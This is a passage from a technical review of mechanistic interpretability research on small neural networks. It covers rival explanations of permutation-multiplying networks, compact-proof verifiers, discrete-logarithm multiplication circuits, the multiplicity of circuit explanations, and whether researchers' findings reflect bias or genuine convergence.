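The same two representations also accounted for practically all of both tables of input weights and about 94% of the output weights. Each table could have varied in 120 independent directions, but the input tables varied in only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.

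The neurons also divided cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign representation and two that were never active. Entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) explained 88% of the variance of the standard neurons, though ρ(ab), which represents the product the network must compute, explained only 11.3%. The researchers could reconstruct the 4 × 4 matrices almost perfectly from the part of the activations that depended on ρ(ab).

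Finally, they ran ablations. Removing the standard ρ(ab) from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the parts that depended on ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone made no difference.

The weak point was the multiplication itself. Chughtai and colleagues worked it out only for the sign, where each matrix is a single number. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four ReLU neurons are enough, two for each absolute value:

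|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

They expected larger matrices to work similarly but did not show how. When they plotted the input weights in two dimensions, the permutations also clustered into cosets of a 12-member subgroup. They set this clue aside because the subgroup changed between training runs and the plotting method involves chance, so they found it hard to say whether the clusters meant anything.

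### Detecting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup and trained 128 networks on permutations of five elements and 100 on permutations of six. They too used representations for the first half of their investigation. Then they examined the sums that reach each neuron before ReLU. A histogram of what one neuron receives from the left input, a, had a few sharp spikes. The contribution was nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 members, so the contributions from all 120 permutations clustered around six values.

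To find out how common this was, they defined a score for any neuron and any subgroup H:

C = (sum of the variances within each coset of H) / (variance over all permutations)

A score near zero means that the neuron's input depends almost entirely on the coset. The score for the neuron in the histogram fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 between training steps 100,000 and 130,000. The permutations of five elements have only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could test every one on every neuron. Across both sets of networks, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these scored below a millionth.

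The simplest coset neurons respond to whether permutations are even or odd. One such neuron subtracts the sign of b from the sign of a, where the sign is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. If the signs are equal, the result is zero and the neuron stays inactive. If a is even and b is odd, the result is 2 and the neuron activates, which shows that ab is odd. If a is odd and b is even, ab is also odd, but the result is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. A neuron with the opposite weights detects this case. Every network had at least two sign neurons, but the sign only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60.

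Most of the work falls to neurons that each check the position of one card. Consider a neuron that tests whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. Permutation b moves this card to some intermediate place, and permutation a fills place 1 from some place. The card arrives in place 1 exactly when these are the same place. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron receives these contributions:

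| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a, if it fills place 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From b, if it moves the card in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If b moves the card to place 2 and a then moves it to place 1, the neuron receives −2 + 2 = 0. If a instead keeps the card in place 1 where it is, the neuron receives −2 + 4 = 2 and becomes active. If a fills place 1 from place 4, the sum is −4 and ReLU sets it to zero, even though the card has gone elsewhere. Here too, a second neuron with all its weights reversed is active when the sum is negative, and the two activations add up to the absolute value of the sum.

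An active neuron therefore means that ab does not move the card in place 5 to place 1, and the output weights lower the logits of the 24 permutations that do, relative to the rest. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, the right answer is the only permutation whose logit is never lowered. Many networks mixed several subgroups, but all of them had at least a few neurons of this kind.

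When the team removed every neuron that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 five-element networks lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. Removing every neuron that scored 0.00001 or more eliminated 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy was still 100%. The remaining neurons, which were the most sharply divided by cosets, evidently accounted for most of the networks' accuracy.

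Stander and colleagues then tested the coset explanation by changing the networks. If all that matters is whether the two contributions sum to zero, reversing both signs should not reduce accuracy, but reversing only one should reduce it severely. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, since each neuron would then also compute what its partner computes. The average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They called this "a very strange property" that the matrix explanation does not predict.

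### Evidence that fits both explanations

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication supports cosets equally well. The logits are the clearest example, because no test of them alone could tell the two procedures apart. A network that counts the one-card cosets containing both ab and c is counting the cards that ab and c send to the same place. The trace of the standard representation is that number minus one, and subtracting one from every logit does not change the prediction.

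The same holds for the weights. A list of weights that depends only on where one card goes is a constant plus a combination of entries from the standard representation, so neurons that check a card's position also look like standard neurons. Activations that indicate where each card went contain enough information to reconstruct ρ(ab), whether or not the network multiplied any matrices. Removing that information would also break a coset detector.

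The explanations hardly differ for the sign of a permutation. Stander and colleagues agree that the network multiplies signs, which also fits the coset explanation because the even and odd permutations are cosets. They found no evidence that the network multiplies larger matrices.

Other findings count against a purely matrix-based explanation. One is the spikes in the histogram, since there is no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture of entries from a 4 × 4 matrix to be constant on cosets. Another is the output weights, which had an average correlation of 0.81 for neurons that detect the same coset, but about zero for neurons whose subgroups differed only in which card they hold fixed, or in a similar relabelling.

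However, cosets cannot explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since most subgroups allow several. For example, one ten-member subgroup involves both five-dimensional representations equally, yet its neurons concentrated on one or the other, depending on the training run. Stander and colleagues took this as a sign that the representations were incidental, since neurons with different representations performed the same function, but acknowledged that they could not explain the concentration.

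*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions, which had looked like the best evidence for cosets, on networks that add modulo 53. A prime modulus allows only approximate cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks. Yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

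| Change to the network | Permutations of five | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two tables of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

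The absolute value also reduced the loss of the addition networks, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues had tested predictions of the coset explanation that could have turned out false. But confirming them did little to distinguish it from other explanations, because a network with a different algorithm passes the same tests.

### A short list of vectors

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices and the cosets come from the same structure. Each irreducible representation the network uses has a short list of vectors, and its matrices only reorder that list. The standard representation's vectors are the five corners mentioned earlier, p₁ to p₅, one for each place. If a permutation moves the card in place 2 to place 4, its matrix turns p₂ into p₄.

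The vectors are visible in the weights. In a network trained on permutations of four elements, the team extracted four points that formed a tetrahedron, and in one trained on the even permutations of five elements, the points formed an icosahedron.

Each neuron is built from two vectors on the list, pᵢ and pⱼ, and a direction v that all neurons with the same list share. Up to scale, its weights are

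from a: pᵢ · ρ(a)v
from b: −v · ρ(b)pⱼ
to answer c: −pᵢ · ρ(c)pⱼ

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The direction v gives every place k a score, sₖ = v · pₖ. The neuron receives the score of the place from which a fills place i, minus the score of the place to which b moves the card in place j. This is the position-checking neuron described above, in which the five places had the scores 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

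There is one such neuron, or a set that adds up to one, for every pair of vectors on the list. Adding up all 25 pairs shows how the whole circuit works. Apart from a constant and an overall scale,

logit for c = −Σⱼ ReLU(s[place from which a fills c(j)] − s[b(j)])

where b(j) and c(j) are the places to which b and c move the card in place j. For the right answer, the two places in each term are the same, so every term is zero. For any wrong answer, some of the places differ. The differences in score add up to zero over the five cards, so if the five scores are all different, at least one difference must be positive, and the logit drops below zero. With the scores in the example, the closest wrong answers have a logit of −2. At no point does the network need the full product of two 4 × 4 matrices.

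The formula also explains the strange result with the absolute value. Because the differences add up to zero, only the symmetric part of ReLU matters, as in the addition networks. The absolute value doubles that part, which also doubles the gap between the right answer and every other answer. A network that is already right therefore becomes more confident.

Wu and colleagues arrived at this in small steps. They expressed each neuron's weights as three matrices, one for each input and one for the output. They guessed, by analogy with modular addition, that the output matrix would be proportional to the product of the other two, and it was. Each matrix consisted of just two vectors, one of which was the same throughout a representation. They sorted the remaining vectors with a standard clustering program, which found a few tight clusters. They then checked that the permutations shuffled the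 cluster centres among themselves. They based this search on representation theory, but no proposed algorithm had included the list of vectors.

Wu and colleagues show that each neuron draws on one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and that its inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. They prove that a list of weights with both properties must come from a shuffled list of vectors, so for a single table of input weights, the new description combines the two old ones. Neither earlier team had described the relationship between neurons. The matrix explanation did not explain the ReLU step. The coset explanation required certain sums to be zero but did not specify the other sums or the output weights, and many choices that meet its conditions would make a poor network.

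The list of vectors also explains a puzzling result from 2023. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often. But in 50 training runs, the standard representation appeared far more often than its product with the sign, which also has 4 × 4 matrices and performs better for the same total size of weights. The standard representation needs a list of only five vectors, and hence 25 neurons. Its product with the sign needs ten vectors and 100 neurons, which is most of the hidden layer. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared, would need 400 neurons. In general, the shorter the list, the more often networks learned the representation. However, networks can learn a representation without having enough neurons for a complete set. One of the five-dimensional representations would need 144, and some networks with 128 learned it.

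### Turning an explanation into a proof

Both earlier explanations had passed the tests their authors devised, so Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would expose gaps. They used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Trying every input proves exactly how accurate a network is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone with that understanding should be able to prove a minimum accuracy in less time. An explanation is therefore judged by the accuracy it guarantees and the time the proof takes.

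Gross and colleagues developed the method on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. These networks had attention but no feed-forward layer. The proofs got shorter as the researchers understood the networks better, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise. Real weights deviate slightly from any tidy explanation, and a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of these deviations. The proofs also taught the researchers nothing essentially new about the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for explanations from any source, because it favors those that are both accurate and simple.

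*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) centers on a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a "worst-case bound" on performance. The verifier must never overstate the network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee. For the permutation networks, the explanation labels each neuron with its representation and its vectors. The verifier then works in four steps.

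1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer's logit over the best wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the ideal.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those inputs, the real network must be right.

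For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the deviations can reduce that lead by at most 7, it still leads by at least 3 in the real network. If the deviations could reduce the lead by up to 12, the verifier would have to count the input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

The verifier saves time by using symmetry. In the idealised network, the logit of c depends only on how c differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs and the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. Estimating the error takes longer, but still less time than running the real network on every pair.

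Wu and colleagues applied the verifier to 100 networks trained on permutations of five elements. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. That doesn't include the time spent finding the vectors and labeling the neurons, which the team did several times per network, keeping the labels that gave the best guarantee. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

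The team also built a verifier from the coset explanation, but it could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Its idealised networks had a positive margin, but the possible error was far larger than that margin. The matrix explanation offered no shortcut through the ReLU step, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. They warn against reading too much into a zero, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset networks may have been harsher than necessary. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only reflect a clumsy proof. A later approach produces a mechanistic estimate of accuracy instead of a guarantee.

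### The other half of the networks

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks that got poor guarantees and found that many did not match the explanation. In some, the direction v varied from neuron to neuron, so the scores no longer cancelled properly. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, and the team suspects that training had got stuck on a poor solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. One or both of these faults affected 45 of the 100 networks. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

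All 100 networks had both the single representations that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the cosets that Stander and colleagues reported. The fuller description covers little more than half of the networks, whereas these two partial ones apply to them all. It does worse on some other groups. The same faults affected 48% of networks trained on permutations of four elements and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

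Later work has not settled the matter. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses permutations of five elements as a comparison task, still cites representations and cosets as alternative accounts. The most relevant advance is a theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026). They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and used a simplified loss that is accurate early in training, while the logits are small. They prove that, for any finite group and almost any random start, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Each of the neuron's matrices ends up consisting of just two vectors, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices.

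Wu and colleagues found this structure in individual neurons, and it explains the concentration, which cosets could not. But the theorem does not require the vectors to come from a short list. For groups in which order does not matter, such as remainders, He and colleagues prove that the neurons' phases spread evenly around the circle instead of gathering at a few points. Wu and colleagues speculate that permutation networks with missing pairs do something similar, approximating an integral as the addition networks do. If so, some of the networks they could not explain may work more like the Pizza than like a set of coset detectors, but nobody has shown this from the weights.

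## Why do recovered circuits tend to match concepts researchers already hold?

Most of the algorithms that researchers have reported from small neural networks use waves, rotations, matrices and cosets, all of which were standard mathematics long before anyone trained a neural network. Even the list of vectors in the permutation networks, which no team had proposed beforehand, came from a search based on representation theory. Researchers may be finding what they know how to look for, or networks trained on mathematical tasks may arrive at the same mathematics that people did, in which case the familiar findings are correct. Researchers' choices could bias the results in at least five ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

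### Easy tasks

Researchers pick tasks that are simple to define and study, a habit Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Success on these tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain the rest of a network's behaviour. Attempts on less convenient tasks have gone less well. Choosing a task also brings in a human concept from the start, because a person decides which inputs belong together. In language models, the resulting circuit can match the network's average behaviour on the task but match its behaviour on individual inputs poorly.

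One way to check for this effect is to test harder tasks and see whether the familiar structure disappears. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on subtraction, multiplication and a range of polynomials, all modulo 97. For sums of powers such as a² + b², and for expressions that factorise, the weights showed mixtures of the wave patterns found in simpler arithmetic. No clear pattern emerged for harder polynomials that do not factorise, but the networks had failed to grok in those cases, so there may have been no general algorithm to find.

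Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, propose a rule for which polynomials small networks can learn. They conjecture that a network with one hidden layer gets every unseen input right if the task has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) mod p

where g₁, g₂ and h each replace one number with another. In other words, the task must reduce to addition. The expression a² + b² qualifies, because g₁ and g₂ can square their inputs. The expression a³ + ab² + b does not, and Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reports that neither transformers nor simpler networks generalised on it, even when they trained on more than 90% of all input pairs. The conjecture agrees with the team's experiments, but they have not proved it. If it is right, researchers who study arithmetic on two inputs have little choice of task, because the tasks that small networks can learn are mostly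 disguised addition.

An easy task does not guarantee a familiar algorithm. Modular addition is about as easy as these tasks get, yet researchers recognised the Fourier transform in the network's solution only in retrospect. The choice of tasks probably better explains why the published algorithms are tidy than why their components are familiar.

### A basis chosen in advance

Researchers also choose the basis in which they examine the weights, and a simple algorithm can look like noise in the wrong basis. The clearest example is multiplication modulo a prime.

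Gromov wrote down exact weights for a network that adds. Networks also learned to multiply, but Gromov reported having "failed to find the analytic expression for the weights" that do this. Furuta and colleagues found that their multiplication networks used all frequencies about equally, whereas addition networks use a handful. Nguyen thought findings like these suggested that multiplication relied on a fundamentally different and less interpretable algorithm.

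In one experiment, however, Furuta and colleagues took a transformer that had learned addition, froze everything except its first table of weights (the embedding) and its last, and trained those two tables on multiplication. With little training data, this helped the network learn. When they instead froze the embedding from addition and trained everything else, the network learned less well. It apparently had to represent numbers differently for multiplication but could reuse the layers between the two tables.

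The discrete logarithm provides that representation. When divided by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6 exactly once. This makes 3 a generator modulo 7, and the discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that produces it.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

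To multiply 2 by 6, add their logarithms, 2 and 3. The sum is 5, and 3⁵ leaves 5, which is right because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 leaves 5. The logarithms wrap around at 6, since 3⁶ leaves 1 again. For 4 × 5 the logarithms add up to 9, which wraps to 3, and 3³ leaves 6, the same as 20 does. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled. (Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.)

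To multiply numbers modulo a prime, a network could place each number on a circle according to its discrete logarithm and then proceed as in addition. Anyone who plotted its weights in the usual order 1, 2, 3 and so on would see no clear pattern. An ordinary Fourier transform wouldn't reveal one either, because the cosine and sine of a wave in the logarithm, taken together, have exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency except zero. This follows from a standard result about Gauss sums.

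In June 2026 Nguyen repeated the best-known addition experiment on multiplication modulo 113, with the same transformer design and training settings. The network memorised its training pairs within about 500 passes and grokked between passes 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the network twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them sorted by their logarithms, again with 3 as the generator. The second analysis amounts to the Fourier transform of the multiplicative group, the numbers from 1 to 112 under multiplication modulo 113.

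| Measurement | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding table's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of energy at a neuron's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single frequency dominates. Nguyen counted a frequency as key if it was more than five times as strong as the median, and found four: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Plots of the neurons' activations, with both inputs in logarithm order, showed diagonal stripes, as expected from neurons that respond to the sum of the two logarithms. Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80% of the random starts with modulus 113, but does not describe what the other networks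 did.

Sorting by logarithm has no adjustable settings, because choosing a different generator would only renumber the frequencies. A spectrum this sparse is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, all of these tests are observational. Nguyen ran no ablations, and borrowed the explanation of how the network combines the angles from the Clock account of addition, which is itself disputed.

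The explanation makes a prediction that an ablation could test. The logarithms of c and 113 − c always differ by 56, so waves with even frequencies have the same value at both. Of the four key frequencies, only 47 is odd. If the network uses only these four, deleting frequency 47 should leave it unable to choose between the right answer and 113 minus the right answer, and its accuracy should fall to about half.

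Doshi and colleagues looked at trained multiplication networks in this order before Nguyen did, though Nguyen's paper mistakenly says they used the ordinary transform. In June 2024 they published exact weights for multiplication in terms of the discrete logarithm. They compared these with the weights of a trained network with 500 neurons and modulus 97, reordered by logarithm. The reordered weights became periodic as the network grokked. Gromov was part of this team, so the failure reported in January 2023 lasted about 17 months. The team's network used neurons that squared their inputs. Nguyen's contribution was to show the same structure in a transformer with ReLU, the kind of network in which Furuta and colleagues had seen every frequency.

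The episode is strong evidence that the basis determines what researchers can see, but weaker evidence that the choice of basis favours familiar algorithms, since here the wrong basis made a familiar algorithm look unfamiliar. Researchers found the right basis because they already knew that logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and this should worry them. If a network's structure were simple only in a basis that nobody had studied, the same procedure would give a flat spectrum, and nobody could tell the network from one with no structure.

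### Comparison with a fixed list

In some studies, researchers write down several possible solutions and ask which one the network resembles most. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. A Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it, generated each sequence. The team fixed a set of chains for training and compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors:

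- one that identifies the training chain behind the sequence from how often each symbol occurs
- one that identifies the chain from how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs
- one that ignores the training chains and predicts from the symbol counts in the sequence so far
- one that ignores them and predicts from the pair counts

When a network is compared with four fixed predictors, one will always be the nearest, even if the match is poor, so the comparison can't identify a fifth strategy. Gibson and colleagues partly guarded against this by also measuring how far the network was from each predictor. During training, the network's loss levelled off near the losses of particular predictors, so it did seem to pass through these strategies. But the labels were sometimes ambiguous. With many training chains, the network could appear close to both predictors that use single symbols,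 because both gave every symbol nearly the same probability.

The list limited only which functions the researchers could recognise. To find the mechanism, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. For the predictor that identifies a chain from pairs, they found a circuit they call novel. It encodes neighbouring pairs, pools them into a summary of the chain, and decodes the summary into a prediction. In a simplified model, the same kind of circuit could also imitate the predictor that uses only pair counts, so matching the network to an ideal predictor would not have been enough to identify its mechanism. The researchers found the new circuit by looking for the mechanism without a list.

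A list of candidate algorithms is more likely to mislead researchers when they can choose freely how each algorithm's steps correspond to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the correspondence can be an arbitrary function. In its experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only simple correspondences reduces this freedom, but requires an assumption about how the network stores information. Untrained networks are a useful control because if a method also finds the expected algorithm in them, the algorithm came from the researcher.

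### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network would pass the field's usual tests. They needed networks small enough to try every candidate, so they began with one that had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks whether the inputs are 1 and 0, or 0 and 1.

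The team first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly, which gave 85 circuits. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that agreed with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that might carry out their steps. They tested the matches with a causal intervention, swapping in activations from a different input. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

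The problem grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers are higher, because the search left out the larger circuits and any reading that spread a gate over several neurons. The team also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

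These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. An explanation of XOR has to account for only four different inputs, while an explanation of addition modulo 113 has to account for thousands. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The team also counted the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation, which matters less to someone who mainly wants to know the algorithm. Still, the permutation networks had even more inputs, and two teams' different explanations both passed their tests.

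Better tests can remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are equally small. But if a researcher feeds in 0 and sets B to 1 by hand, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation with only A. Doing the same with A rules out the explanation with only B, leaving the one that includes both neurons.

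Evidence from language models is similar, though mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a behaviour can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, because some of the many combinations of connections add up to nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports exhaustive tests of small groups of neurons, in which alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

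Different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, a possibility reflected in the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable choices of analysis led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Some of the variation may also be noise. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a circuit that changes when researchers draw a new sample of data is consistent with there being no unique explanation, but does not prove it.

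These experiments show that researchers often have a choice between explanations, but nobody observed which ones researchers choose. It is plausible that they choose familiar ones, since Méloux and colleagues note that the field has no systematic way to decide which algorithms to test, and a researcher who stops at the first algorithm that passes will stop at one somebody had already thought of.

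### Unpublished failures

If researchers studied ten networks and published only the two they could explain, the published algorithms would look familiar even if most learned algorithms were not. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn of cherry-picked achievements, confirmation bias and "human-imposed narratives". Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers go through several rounds of guessing and testing but usually publish only the final description. These are informed opinions about the field's habits. Neither review counts abandoned projects, which would be hard to do because a project that ends without a paper leaves few traces.

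Some failures are published, usually alongside a success. Gromov reported failing on multiplication, Furuta and colleagues reported the polynomials that showed no clear patterns, and ARC published its failure to understand a network with 432 weights. Other failures show in how researchers select networks. Zhong and colleagues set aside most of their transformers before classifying the rest, and nearly half of the permutation networks that Wu and colleagues examined did not fit their description. So even in published work, the share of networks without a complete familiar explanation can be large. These reports are some evidence against deliberate concealment, but they don't cover the projects that never became papers.

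### The case for convergence

Recovered circuits may match concepts researchers already hold simply because networks do compute with those concepts. The task and the training process together might leave a network few alternatives, and there is a good argument that this is true for modular addition.

Part of it comes from a calculation that Gromov did by hand. Consider a neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. Expanding the square produces a term in a + b:

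(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + other terms

If the neuron's outgoing weights form a wave with phase φ₁ + φ₂, the useful terms from many neurons reinforce one another at the right answer, while the other terms have unrelated phases and mostly cancel. Gromov then trained networks from random starts and found that their phases nearly satisfied this condition with either of two training methods. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases would, so the networks needed fewer neurons. The calculation was not entirely independent of earlier findings, since a blog post had already described the wave method in a transformer.

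Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, went further and proved that the best networks of this kind must use waves. They judged networks by their margin, which is the right answer's lead on the input pair where that lead is smallest. Multiplying all the weights by ten would increase the margin without changing the algorithm, so they asked which network has the largest margin for a fixed total size of weights. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that when training penalises large weights only very slightly, the network with the lowest possible penalised loss has nearly the largest possible margin. This is a reason to expect trained networks to approach the maximum.

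The result applies to networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, and to addition modulo a prime p. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency. Its weights for a, b and the answer c are waves of equal height, and the phases for a and b add up to the phase for c.
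- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

A short calculation shows why a neuron should use only one frequency. Let u₁, v₁ and z₁ be the strengths of frequency 1 in the neuron's weights for a, b and c, and likewise for the other frequencies. If the phases line up, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

u₁v₁z₁ + u₂v₂z₂ + u₃v₃z₃ + …

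The size of a neuron's weights depends on the sum of the squares of all these strengths. Suppose this sum is limited to 3. A neuron that uses one frequency has three strengths of 1 and contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies has six strengths of about 0.71 and contributes 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. With four frequencies, the contribution drops to 0.5. Because the three strengths for each frequency multiply together, a neuron contributes more when it concentrates its weights on fewer frequencies.

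The network as a whole needs every frequency because the margin depends on the worst case. A single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. When all the frequencies have equal weight, every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by the same amount.

The waves follow from a calculation about margins and weights, not from anyone's interpretation of a trained network, so for networks that meet the conditions, the Fourier description can't be an artefact of researchers having looked for waves. Morwani and colleagues also constructed weights that get every sum right without being sparse in frequency, but these have a smaller margin. The task alone therefore doesn't force a network to use waves, but the pressure for a large margin rules out the alternatives.

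Their experiments support the theory. When they trained networks with squaring neurons and penalized the theorem's measure of weight size, the margin approached the predicted maximum and almost every neuron used a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on large weights, about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights was at one frequency. The researchers also proved a similar result for networks that compose permutations of up to five elements, where each neuron uses a single irreducible representation.

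However, the theorem assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, whereas networks that grok are trained on only part of it. It also requires 1,190 neurons for permutations of five elements, but the networks in the dispute over cosets had 128. Finally, it identifies the best network but does not prove that training will find it. The later theorem by He and colleagues, on how training drives neurons towards single representations, partly addresses this last gap.

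The theorem also predicts that every frequency will appear. This is true of the simplest networks, but transformers use only a handful of frequencies. The proof relies on the symmetry of the addition table, in which every answer plays the same role. Finding the second-largest number in a list has no such symmetry between possible values, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a familiar algorithm there.

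### Telling bias from convergence

Researchers' interpretations can be biased even when networks have converged on similar solutions. The permutation networks had the same regularities in their weights, but two teams described the computation differently. To separate the effect of bias from that of convergence, an experiment has to keep the task the same and change the algorithm.

The weights that Morwani and colleagues constructed would make this possible for modular addition. An experimenter could give researchers a set of networks that all add perfectly, some trained in the usual way and some with the constructed weights, without saying which is which. If the researchers reported the wave algorithm for every network, they would be reading it into the weights. If they found it only in the trained networks and recognised that the others worked differently, that would be good evidence of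 convergence. Wu and colleagues ran something like part of this experiment when they applied the tests for cosets to networks without exact cosets and got much the same results.

Convergence also implies that the structure should change in predictable ways when the training changes. Researchers could calculate which weights would have the largest margin under a different penalty and publish the prediction before training the networks. If the predicted weights were not waves and the networks matched them, a bias towards waves would not explain the match. The most convincing result would be a method that, given no information about waves or groups, recovered the circles from a trained network but returned something else for the constructed one.

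## Can a trained network be turned into readable code without guessing its algorithm first?

Researchers found most of the algorithms described so far by first guessing what the weights might contain. An alternative is to choose a programming language in advance, rewrite the whole network in it, and delete every line that doesn't affect the output. Within the limits of that language, the weights determine the program. Researchers have tried this on ordinary small transformers, recurrent networks, and a transformer designed to be readable.

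### A language that mirrors a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a suitable language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The "select" operation compares positions in a sequence and marks, for each one, which others it should read. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions. Together, these two operations correspond to attention. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

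Two lines of RASP are enough to reverse a word:

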